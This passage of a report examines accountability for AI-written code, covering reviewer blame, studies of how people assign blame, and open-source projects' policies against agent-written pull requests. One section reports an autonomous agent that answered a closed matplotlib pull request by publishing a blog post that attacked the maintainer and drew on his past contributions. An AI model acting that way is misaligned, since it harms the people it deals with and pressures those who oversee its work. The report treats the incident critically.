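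Devitt (2022), writing about soldiers who work with AI, holds that people are morally blameworthy only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene and were free to decide. Ignorance is an excuse unless they kept themselves ignorant. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for duties that applies before anything has gone wrong. A duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the support the person has, and not conflict with their other duties. Requiring a driver to take over instantly from a self-driving car fails this test because people can't do it.

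For a code reviewer, these requirements come down to knowledge, control, time and real freedom to refuse. Tom's case is mixed.

The reviewer didn't know that the payment company could confirm a payment late, but he could have learned this from its documentation. He did have control, because the merge gate would have held the change until somebody approved it. Time is the weakest point in the case against him. Reading 340 lines in 11 minutes means 31 lines a minute, and a slower reading would have delayed nine other changes. Whether he was free to refuse depends on what usually happens to reviewers who do. The shop could ask when somebody last held back a change for lack of time to read it, and how their manager reacted. If nobody can remember a case, reviewers may not be free to refuse in practice.

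It can be fair to ask Tom for an explanation even if he met none of these conditions, and it would be useful to learn that he had no time. Blaming him for the double payment requires all four. If the shop's rule is that an approval means the reviewer has read the code, and Tom approved it unread, he made a misleading statement. That is a lesser fault, and he can be responsible for it without being to blame for the double payment, which he might have missed even if he had read the code carefully. He could have avoided this by commenting that he had checked only the tests and leaving the approval to someone else.

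Holding someone accountable for a machine's work is not unfair in itself. Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer quoted in Willison (2026), expects companies to employ "meat shields", people who are accountable for the AI systems they supervise. One of his examples is a lawyer whom a court penalises for submitting a language model's falsehoods. That penalty looks fair by the standard above, because a lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, knows that models invent cases, and can decline to file the document.

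### What can be said against Tom

One reply is that Tom could have declined the review or asked for a smaller change. This is a good reply for one pull request. If he had told Nadia that 340 lines of payment code was too much for that afternoon, she could have waited or sent the 40 lines of working code first. But to read everything he approved, he would have had to turn away most of his queue every week. A reviewer who did that alone would look obstructive, and Nadia would probably find a colleague who was quicker to approve. The reply is much stronger where the whole team refuses to approve changes it hasn't read and its manager supports the policy.

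The incentive argument is that reviewers check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for a change. Fear of blame might lead Tom to focus on payment code and skim the rest, which would be an improvement, but he still wouldn't have time to read everything.

Holding Tom responsible might also make him refuse approval more often, which would pass the problem to the manager, who can solve it. That works only if refusing has milder consequences for him than approving. If the manager complains about slow reviews every Friday and customers are double-charged only once a year, Tom has good reason to keep approving.

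Tom is still at fault even though Nadia chose to submit code she didn't understand, because reviewers are there partly to catch authors' mistakes, including careless ones. Ververs and colleagues quote Simon Willison, who calls it "a dereliction of duty as a software developer" to hand colleagues huge, untested pull requests and leave the rest to review. He is right, and Nadia's fault is a reason not to hold Tom solely responsible. But the conditions for holding Tom responsible also apply to Nadia, who may have had little choice if her employer counts merged pull requests.

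### How people divide blame in experiments

Psychologists have tested whether people take a person's limited control into account when they assign blame. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave each of 250 people one of five versions of a story. In each version, a car drives itself successfully for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over at once. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. The driver was attentive in one version. In the others, the driver was looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming.

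Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they still blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more on a 100-point scale than attentive ones. They blamed daydreamers about as much as drivers who had chosen to look at a screen. In the study's statistical model, participants assigned the car 65 points less responsibility than the driver, and the manufacturer 56 points less. They did not shift blame from the driver to the car or its manufacturer when the driver was less able to act.

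Beckers and colleagues cite other studies in which people did shift the blame to the car or its maker when the driver had no way at all to override the car. People seem to blame a driver who has a steering wheel, even one with no realistic chance to use it. They might blame Tom in the same way because GitHub gives him the option to request changes.

People don't always blame machines less than humans. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 participants. Participants blamed an AI about as much as a human for the same task, but assigned humans more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present and future duties. By contrast, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that swapping the roles of a human user and an AI gave results consistent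 with earlier work in which people blamed a system less than a human for the same decision.

How responsible overseers feel seems to depend on having a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and an AI let participants select from all six, four, two or just one, depending on their group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all, and the last emergency always ended in a crash. Those with a single option felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

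Faas and colleagues warn designers against using the finding to hold people responsible just because they have at least two options, since an option that can't solve the problem is only a pseudo-choice. Their participants rejected every action in under 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. Tom can approve a change or ask for corrections, but refusing may feel just as pointless to him if it only sends the change to a quicker reviewer.

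None of these experiments involved code. A driver has seconds to react, while Tom can leave a pull request open until the morning, so his lack of time is a weaker excuse. Most of the participants were judging strangers in short stories, whereas Tom's colleagues know how long his queue is. In the best evidence from software, the LeadDev survey, respondents were much more likely to hold the requester accountable than the approver. Customers and newspapers might well blame Tom, as the driving study suggests, but developers are more likely to blame Nadia, who requested the change.

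### Who else could answer

Some researchers would keep and strengthen the reviewer's role. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, want reviewers to supervise agents that do much of the inspection, with people making the key decisions. That may save time, but *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) warns that people may remain formally accountable while it becomes less clear who is evaluating the code, and that they may have to review the AI's review as well.

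Responsibility can instead be divided, since the duties that come with owning a change can fall on different people. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) draws a similar distinction in an invented case, where a developer approves a model's code without noticing, through inattention, that it divides by zero, and a student then can't enrol at a university.

The operator is the best person to answer for what goes into a pull request. Nadia knows what she asked for, decides when to submit it and can usually run fewer agents if she falls behind. Many developers already accept this. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online posts, found wide support for the idea that code belongs to whoever submits it, whatever wrote it. Camargo cites a 30-person experiment by Seo, Deldari and Mentis. Participants felt less ownership of the code as the AI wrote more of it, but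 stayed about as willing to be accountable for it in live use.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* proposes that operators show they understand a change when they submit it. This would save Tom some work, but he would still be needed, because Nadia didn't know about late payments either. She could have sincerely explained every line of the code and still been wrong.

Making the team responsible suits problems that no member caused alone, such as a mock payment service that never responds late. It also lets colleagues share out the reviews when one of them has ten waiting. The danger is that the team becomes a small accountability sink, where the group is responsible but no member ever has to speak to a customer. Somebody has to answer on the team's behalf, and the team needs enough control over its workload for that responsibility to be fair.

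These arrangements most often leave out the manager who sets the pace. According to a principle from Davies's book, quoted in A Working Library, people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. Tom's manager could have shortened the queue but couldn't have explained the retry code, so it would be fair to hold the manager responsible for Tom's 11 minutes, but not to expect an answer about late payments. Adding a senior approver, as Amazon reportedly planned, would not change the pace.

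A manager might object that the pace came from a director, who got it from the board. Davies discusses this kind of regress in his newsletter post *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger can be blamed on engineers who ignored warnings about rubber seals, on poor communication between NASA and its contractor, or on a budget that rewarded frequent launches. He thinks all of these explanations can be true at once, and that the choice of which level to analyze largely determines who is blamed. The shop therefore has reason to ask what the person at each level could have changed, and to be suspicious if the inquiry stops just below whoever ordered it.

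Romanchuk and Bondar see three ways to address the responsibility vacuum. A company can limit the number of changes to what people can check, and give up much of the speed it bought agents for. It can let the system merge changes automatically and accept liability as an organisation, though they admit that nobody then answers for individual decisions. Or it can make someone responsible for a whole batch of changes or an entire system.

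Suppose Ines owned all 60 payment changes the shop merges in a month. She would decide which tests every change must pass, closely read a sample rather than all 60, watch for duplicate charges, and stop the merges if something looked wrong. Camargo proposes a similar role for quality engineers, who would define the evidence a service needs before release. For a retry, somebody must show that it "causes no duplicate enrollment or charge", not just that its code runs, and the shop lacked that test.

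Owning a batch also changes what counts as failure. If one payment change in 200 has a serious bug even in a well-run shop, Ines should expect such a bug every three months or so, and punishing her for the first would make little sense. The shop could fairly judge her on whether the rate rises, how quickly she limits the damage and whether the same bug comes back. Customers who paid twice are still harmed, so this standard suits changes whose harm the shop can undo better than ones that might, say, delete medical records.

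The four conditions still apply to Ines. She needs time to read her sample, customers' complaints have to reach her, and she must be able to stop the merges without asking the manager who wants more of them. Otherwise, holding her responsible would be as unfair as holding Tom responsible.

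## Open-source maintainers and unsolicited agent pull requests

The shop employs Nadia, Tom and Ines, so it can at least ask them for an explanation. Much of the code it runs probably comes from open-source projects, where anyone may propose changes. Each project's maintainers, many of them unpaid, decide which changes to accept.

Suppose the shop takes its retry function from a small open-source library that someone named Pavel maintains in the evenings. A stranger's agent opens a pull request that changes how the library handles late replies. Pavel can't tell whether the stranger has read the code. If he merges the change and it fails, he can't make the stranger repair it or even reply. He can block the account, but the stranger may never have planned to come back. Pavel then has to fix the fault himself or leave it for everyone who uses the library, including the shop.

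A company can divide the duties of checking, explaining and repairing a change among the agent's operator, the reviewer and their manager. Pavel takes on nearly all of them when he merges, and keeps them for as long as he maintains the project. But unlike Tom, he can close the pull request unread, and no manager will complain about his slow reviews.

### Minutes to write and minutes to review

The times in this example are assumptions. The stranger asks an agent to fix a reported bug, and the agent changes 60 lines.

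| Step | Stranger's minutes | Pavel's minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent the task | 2 | |
| Glance at the result and open the pull request | 1 | |
| Read the description and the original bug report | | 5 |
| Read the 60 lines and the code around them | | 15 |
| Try the change with a slow reply | | 10 |
| Write comments | | 5 |
| **Total** | **3** | **35** |

The agent might run for 20 minutes, but the stranger doesn't have to watch. Ten such strangers would spend half an hour between them and give Pavel almost six hours of work. If he has four hours a week for the project, he can't finish it in a week. If only one of the ten changes is worth merging, he might have written it faster himself.

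Careful feedback can make the imbalance worse. The stranger takes a minute to paste Pavel's comments into the agent, and Pavel spends another quarter of an hour reading the new version. A developer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* complained that such contributors make the reviewer do the contributor's job of evaluating the output and supplying the next prompt.

Pavel could instead spend two minutes on each pull request deciding whether it deserves a full review. If two of the ten pass, he spends about an hour and a half in total. Most defences that projects have adopted are attempts to find a test that a maintainer can apply quickly and a careless contributor will usually fail.

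LLVM, a large project that makes tools for building compilers, has a "golden rule" that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it, and it calls contributions that fail this rule "extractive". According to LLVM, maintainers used to review almost anything a newcomer sent, because sending a change was a sign of interest from a possible long-term contributor. A plausible patch used to be some evidence of commitment because it took effort to write, but a patch written by an agent is not.

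Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, describe the problem as a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using a shared resource, here reviewers' time, and everyone loses when it runs out. They propose remedies based on Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that manage shared resources well. One difficulty is that farmers who share a pasture will need it next year, whereas someone who wants one merged pull request for a CV loses little if Pavel gives up.

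### How many arrive

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the pressure across 294 popular projects. (A DDoS attack disables a website by flooding it with requests.) The researchers collected about 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues, which are bug reports and other requests, from 2023 to 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly levels from the first two years and used it to project levels for 2025, the year AI-assisted contribution became routine. The estimated effect is the difference between the projected and actual levels.

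The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than projected, or about 520 more a week in total. For people who contributed to a project only once, the share of pull requests merged was 18.18% lower than projected in relative terms, or about nine percentage points. This implies that maintainers merged roughly 40% of these pull requests, rather than the projected 50% or so.

AI tools reached every project at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group, and it didn't record which pull requests involved AI. Its estimates of AI's effect therefore include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. Afroz and colleagues reran the model as if the change had come in January 2024. This produced a false effect for issues but not for pull requests, so the pull request results are more trustworthy. Even so, a lower merge rate would justify stricter defences only if it meant that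 strangers were sending worse code, and it could instead mean that maintainers had become quicker to refuse their pull requests.

Few of the extra pull requests seem to have come from strangers. One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, or one more per project every twelve weeks, and repeat contributors sent the rest. Pull requests to Kibana, a data tool run by the company Elastic, rose from 364 a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to about a third of the total increase for all 294 projects. Many of those probably came from Elastic's own staff.

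The data end in December 2025, and the pressure seems to have grown since. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop" or something similar, and found 1,786 up to July 2026. Of these, 13 were opened in September 2025 and 342 in May 2026.

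Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories received flagged pull requests. Two of them, Transformers (a machine-learning library) and Click (a toolkit for command-line programs), received 42% of the total. The true numbers must be higher, since many maintainers would close a bad pull request without labelling it. Still, the burden seems very uneven, with a few projects swamped and many others seeing an occasional nuisance.

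Flagged changes were typically small, with a median of 37 lines added or deleted, and two-thirds were linked to an issue. They came from 1,074 accounts, most of which had only one flagged pull request. This looks more like the work of many people each trying it once than of a few spammers.

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* describes how the work feels to reviewers. Its 1,154 posts come from Reddit and Hacker News discussions found by searching for "ai slop" in September 2025, so they can't show how common the problem is. Many of them concern workplaces. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, and one reviewer felt like the first human to look at the code.

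The study also distinguishes slop from spam, because slop can come from someone who is trying to help. A clear rule may be enough to change that person's behavior, but it probably won't deter someone who is collecting merged pull requests to impress employers.

### What projects ask of contributors

Many popular projects now have a written policy on AI contributions. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) looked for policies in 1,000 of the most popular GitHub projects and found 118. A few months later, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched 2,000 projects, added 36 well-known projects and organisations, and classified 281 policies.

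| | 118 policies | 281 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Allow AI help with code | 78% | 83.3% |
| Reject it | 22% ("discourage") | 14.9% ("forbid") |
| Require disclosure | 51% | 48.8% |
| Require human involvement | 74% | 67.3% (a high level) |

Hora and colleagues see no sign that policies are becoming more restrictive. The two columns are weak evidence of a trend, because "discourage" covers more policies than "forbid". The later study also covered the instruction files that projects write for coding agents, which are more common in projects that welcome agents. But both studies contradict the impression that open source is increasingly rejecting AI. They also suggest that only about 12% of popular projects had a policy.

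In the later study, 43.4% of policies made the human contributor accountable for the change, and none said the contributor was not accountable. The rules of five projects show what this involves. The five include Ghostty, a terminal program created by Mitchell Hashimoto; webpack, a tool that packages code for websites and has an *AI Usage Policy*; and Asterisk, telephone software with an *AI Policy*.

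| Project | AI-written code | Disclosure | The contributor must | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed | Wanted, but no longer through a required tag | Review all of it and take full responsibility | Maintainers may reject it without detailed review |
| LLVM | Allowed, except for beginners' tasks | Expected if substantial | Review it before asking others to, and answer questions | Maintainers ask for a justification and may have the discussion locked |
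| Ghostty | Allowed for accepted issues | Always required | Understand it and be able to explain it without AI | Closure, a ban or public denouncement |
| webpack | Allowed | Encouraged | Review it before asking others to, and answer questions | Not stated |
| Asterisk | Allowed | Required, with a summary | Be able to debug and own it | Maintainers may close it without further review |

If contributors are required to understand their code, Pavel can easily test this by asking why the function retries once, and close the pull request if the answer makes no sense. The stranger could have an agent write the answer, which may be why 27.8% of the 281 policies forbid AI-written comments and discussion even though most allow AI-written code.

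Asterisk's policy is slightly inconsistent. Under it, contributors should understand every detail, but they should also comment on their own pull request to explain how they checked any parts they don't fully understand. The second instruction is more realistic, and it is more useful to reviewers because the comments show them where to look.

Disclosure is meant to help reviewers judge how much scrutiny a change needs, but it depends on contributors being honest. Only 13.9% of the flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues examined disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked, although not every project required it. Some projects want a line in the commit naming the tool, but Requests, a Python library, requires contributors to remove any line crediting an AI as co-author and take ownership of all the code.

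Under an outright ban, maintainers can close a pull request because it contains AI-written code, without arguing about its quality. The Zig programming language project, for example, accepts no model-written code or prose. But maintainers usually can't prove that a model wrote something, so although honest contributors will obey the ban, others may hide that they used a model.

### The kernel's disappearing tag

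The Linux kernel has changed its disclosure rule twice in 2026. Contributors had to add an Assisted-by tag naming the AI tool and the exact model. In July, Brauner (2026) shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM" in *coding-assistants*, arguing that naming models gave companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. In the discussion of the patch, the documentation's maintainer said that at least one kernel maintainer was already removing the tags before applying patches.

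In October, kernel maintainers agreed to drop the requirement to declare AI use in the permanent history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post that strongly criticises the decision, quotes a report that maintainers "still want to know about how a patch was created", although Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) made the change sound like the end of disclosure. They want the information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* had already asked contributors to describe their tools there and, for short sessions, to include the prompts.

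LPAR objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether a model wrote the code. That is a loss for researchers and anyone investigating a failure, but a smaller one than it seems, because some maintainers had removed the tags and the history was never a reliable record. A paragraph in the cover letter is more useful than a tag to a reviewer deciding how to read a patch.

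The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* still forbids agents to sign off on patches and still requires the human submitter to review all generated code. It also requires an assistant that finds a bug to try to reproduce it unless it is trivial, write a fix, test it, and state plainly what it couldn't test. The assistant must never send anything itself. These steps move work from the maintainer to the submitter's machine, where it takes the submitter very little effort.

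### Refusing before reading

Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against slop in the 281 policies. The most common were closing pull requests with little or no review (91), banning or blocking users (39) and forbidding autonomous agents (26).

Closing a pull request takes the least effort. Half of the unmerged pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample were closed within about six hours. Bans are probably less effective than they look, since most of the flagged accounts had only one flagged pull request and a ban can't recover the time already spent on it. Bans do stop people who open many pull requests, such as the contributor who opened 52.

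Rules against autonomous agents rely partly on the agents to follow them. Under the policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, any agent working without human oversight must stop and remove the project from its list of targets. This works only if the agent reads and follows the policy. LLVM also bans agents that act in its spaces without a person's approval, including automated reviewers that post comments nobody has checked.

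Other projects make people discuss a change before they write it. In January 2026, Hashimoto announced that Ghostty would take AI-assisted pull requests only for issues the project had already accepted, according to Continue's *We're Losing Open Contribution* (2026). If Pavel did the same, he could turn down a bad idea in a minute instead of reviewing 60 lines that implement it. He could still receive bad code for an idea he had accepted.

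GitHub lets a project restrict pull requests to its collaborators, the people it has given access, or turn them off entirely. PocketBase, which makes database software, has temporarily limited them to collaborators and asks everyone else to open an issue with a link to their code. A maintainer can then look at the code if the issue interests them. Projects can also use GitHub Actions, the platform's automation service, to close pull requests that lack a completed template or evidence of testing. Kilo Code, a coding agent, instead asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at once. This restrains one person running many agents but doesn't limit the total number of pull requests from many people.

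Hashimoto has also published Vouch, a system in which a project's trusted contributors vouch for newcomers by posting a comment. A project can configure an automated check to reject pull requests from people nobody has vouched for. Contributors can also denounce someone, which blocks that person. Ghostty's list of denounced people is public so that other projects can use it, which saves them time but could also spread one maintainer's mistake.

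The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, removed an incentive instead. In January 2026 it stopped paying people who reported security flaws, which it had done for six years. According to Afroz and colleagues, the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30 as AI-generated reports arrived, so the team had to read three to five times as many reports to find each real flaw. The payments were for bug reports, not pull requests, but the same reasoning applies to any project that offers rewards. Pavel has no payments to end. If strangers want merged pull requests for their CVs, the reward comes from employers and from the activity record on their GitHub profiles.

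### The agent that matplotlib turned away

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh closed a pull request from an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The pull request offered a small speed improvement, a task the project had reserved for people learning to contribute. The agent then published a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh said it had searched his past contributions for material to use against him. The agent later posted an apology, and the person running it said anonymously that they hadn't told it to write the attack.

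The agent argued that maintainers should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. This argument is good for an urgent repair, because users benefit from the fix either way, but much weaker for a beginner's task. An experienced maintainer could have made the same edit in minutes, but the project had left it undone so that a person could learn from it. LLVM gives this reason for forbidding AI on its own "good first issues".

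The dispute also shows how little a project can do when it doesn't know who operates an agent. If Nadia's agent insulted Tom, he could speak to her or to their manager. Shambaugh could close the pull request and describe publicly what had happened, but he couldn't make anyone answer for it. Refusing the pull request should have taken him a minute, but it caused him far more trouble than that.

### Signing for code that a model wrote

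Contributors to the Linux kernel add a Signed-off-by line to certify that they have the right to submit their code. Many other projects also require this statement, called the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). In early 2026, developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, disagreed about whether anyone could truthfully make the statement about AI-assisted code.

The Node.js dispute began when Matteo Collina, a long-standing contributor, opened a pull request of almost 19,000 lines in about 80 files, which he had built with Claude Code over Christmas. *The DCO Debate* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) is Collina's own account, in which he writes that he designed the architecture, checked every line and was open about using AI. Another collaborator objected on legal grounds and started a petition against AI-assisted development in the project's core.

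The objection is that contributors can't certify a right to submit a model's output if they can't tell where it came from. Models learn from code under many licences, some of them incompatible with Node.js's, and can sometimes reproduce passages of it. The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) puts the burden of proof on the person who signs. Calling the model a tool doesn't meet that burden, because the command that copies files is also a tool, and nobody would accept copied code on that ground.

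Collina replies that the DCO concerns responsibility, not how somebody produced the code. He cites the kernel's policy, under which a human signs and takes responsibility. He also cites Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software, which argues that the DCO has never required every line to be the contributor's own creative expression. Red Hat adds that companies' earlier fears about people slipping copyrighted code into projects proved mostly unfounded. The OpenJS Foundation, the legal body behind Node.js, consulted its lawyers and had no objection. When Collina published his account in March, the Node.js technical steering committee was due to vote on the question.

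Red Hat's argument addresses the view that a contributor must have written every line, but it doesn't fully resolve the objector's question of how a contributor can know where the lines came from. By promising to take responsibility, Collina commits to dealing with the consequences if the code turns out to be copied. His promise isn't evidence that the code wasn't copied, just as Tom's willingness to answer for an approval isn't evidence that he read the diff.

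People who write code by hand can't prove that they haven't copied it either. A programmer may unknowingly reproduce a function they read years ago, and projects have always accepted their signatures. If that standard is good enough for people, the objection to AI depends on how often and how much models copy, and the two sides would have to measure that to settle the dispute. LLVM leaves the legal questions open, makes contributors responsible for having the right to submit their code, and promises to remove anything that breaks the rule. Maintainers would have to remove it, possibly years later and after other code had come to depend on it.

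The size of Collina's pull request, 19,000 lines, may have been the more immediate problem. Reading it once at 500 lines an hour would take 38 hours, which is more than nine weeks of Pavel's evenings. Few maintainers would read that many lines from a stranger, whereas Collina is a known contributor who can answer questions and will probably still be there next year.

### What honest newcomers lose

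Afroz and colleagues also interviewed 11 maintainers about possible defences and then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one.

| Defence | Likely or very likely to adopt it |
|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests | 73% |
| Closing pull requests with obvious warning signs, unreviewed | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their change | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure | 63% |
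| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Requiring verified identity or an endorsement | 39% |
| Sharing the sorting of submissions among more people | 34% |

The two most popular options are also among the easiest to run. These answers show which options people would accept, but not whether they work. Sharing the work, for example, might well help a project that had more volunteers. AI reviewers may not help even the projects that have them, since *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* found that maintainers' workload rose after their projects adopted one.

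Afroz and colleagues warn that projects trying to protect their reviewers may turn away the people who would eventually have replaced them. An older study cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that casual contributors wrote less than 2% of the commits in popular projects but made up almost half of the contributors. Losing them would hardly affect next month's code, but it could matter a great deal in five years, when a maintainer wants to stop and nobody else knows the library.

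Many of the warning signs also apply to beginners. Raskin and colleagues counted 82 pull requests that maintainers had flagged or closed because of the author's profile, such as a new account that had opened several in a short time. In another 117, the only reason maintainers gave was that the change looked AI-generated. One of the maintainers interviewed by Afroz and colleagues said, "If it looks like it is AI-generated, we will just close the PR." A first-time contributor who used a model to polish their English could easily have a pull request closed for that reason.

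Maintainers gave no explanation for 439 of the flagged pull requests, about a quarter, which was more than for any single reason they did give. Of these, 339 were in Transformers and Click, the two busiest projects. It is understandable that a maintainer closing many bad pull requests doesn't explain each one, but a beginner learns nothing from an unexplained closure. Only 4.1% of pull request authors protested. Raskin and colleagues take this as some reassurance that the maintainers were usually right, although a discouraged newcomer may leave without protesting.

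Pavel's own time still has to come first. He doesn't owe strangers free labour, and if he burns out, newcomers lose the project too. No one has shown that these defences drive away more good contributors than bad ones, and Hora and colleagues leave that question to future research.

Some defences seem fairer than others that take about the same effort. An honest beginner can, in their first week, follow a rule that contributors must discuss the issue first, or show the bug and the fix working. They can't change the age of their account, and a vouching system can be just as hard on someone who knows nobody in the project. Respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* similarly gave more weight to how a newcomer took part in the current review than to the newcomer's past reputation.

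A project can also refuse a pull request but give the contributor another chance. The bot used by Refined GitHub, a browser extension, closes pull requests that look AI-generated but invites a human who has tested the change to add a screenshot or video. Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, tells people to resubmit if they think its bot has made a mistake. Once somebody has set up such a message, sending it takes none of Pavel's 35 minutes.
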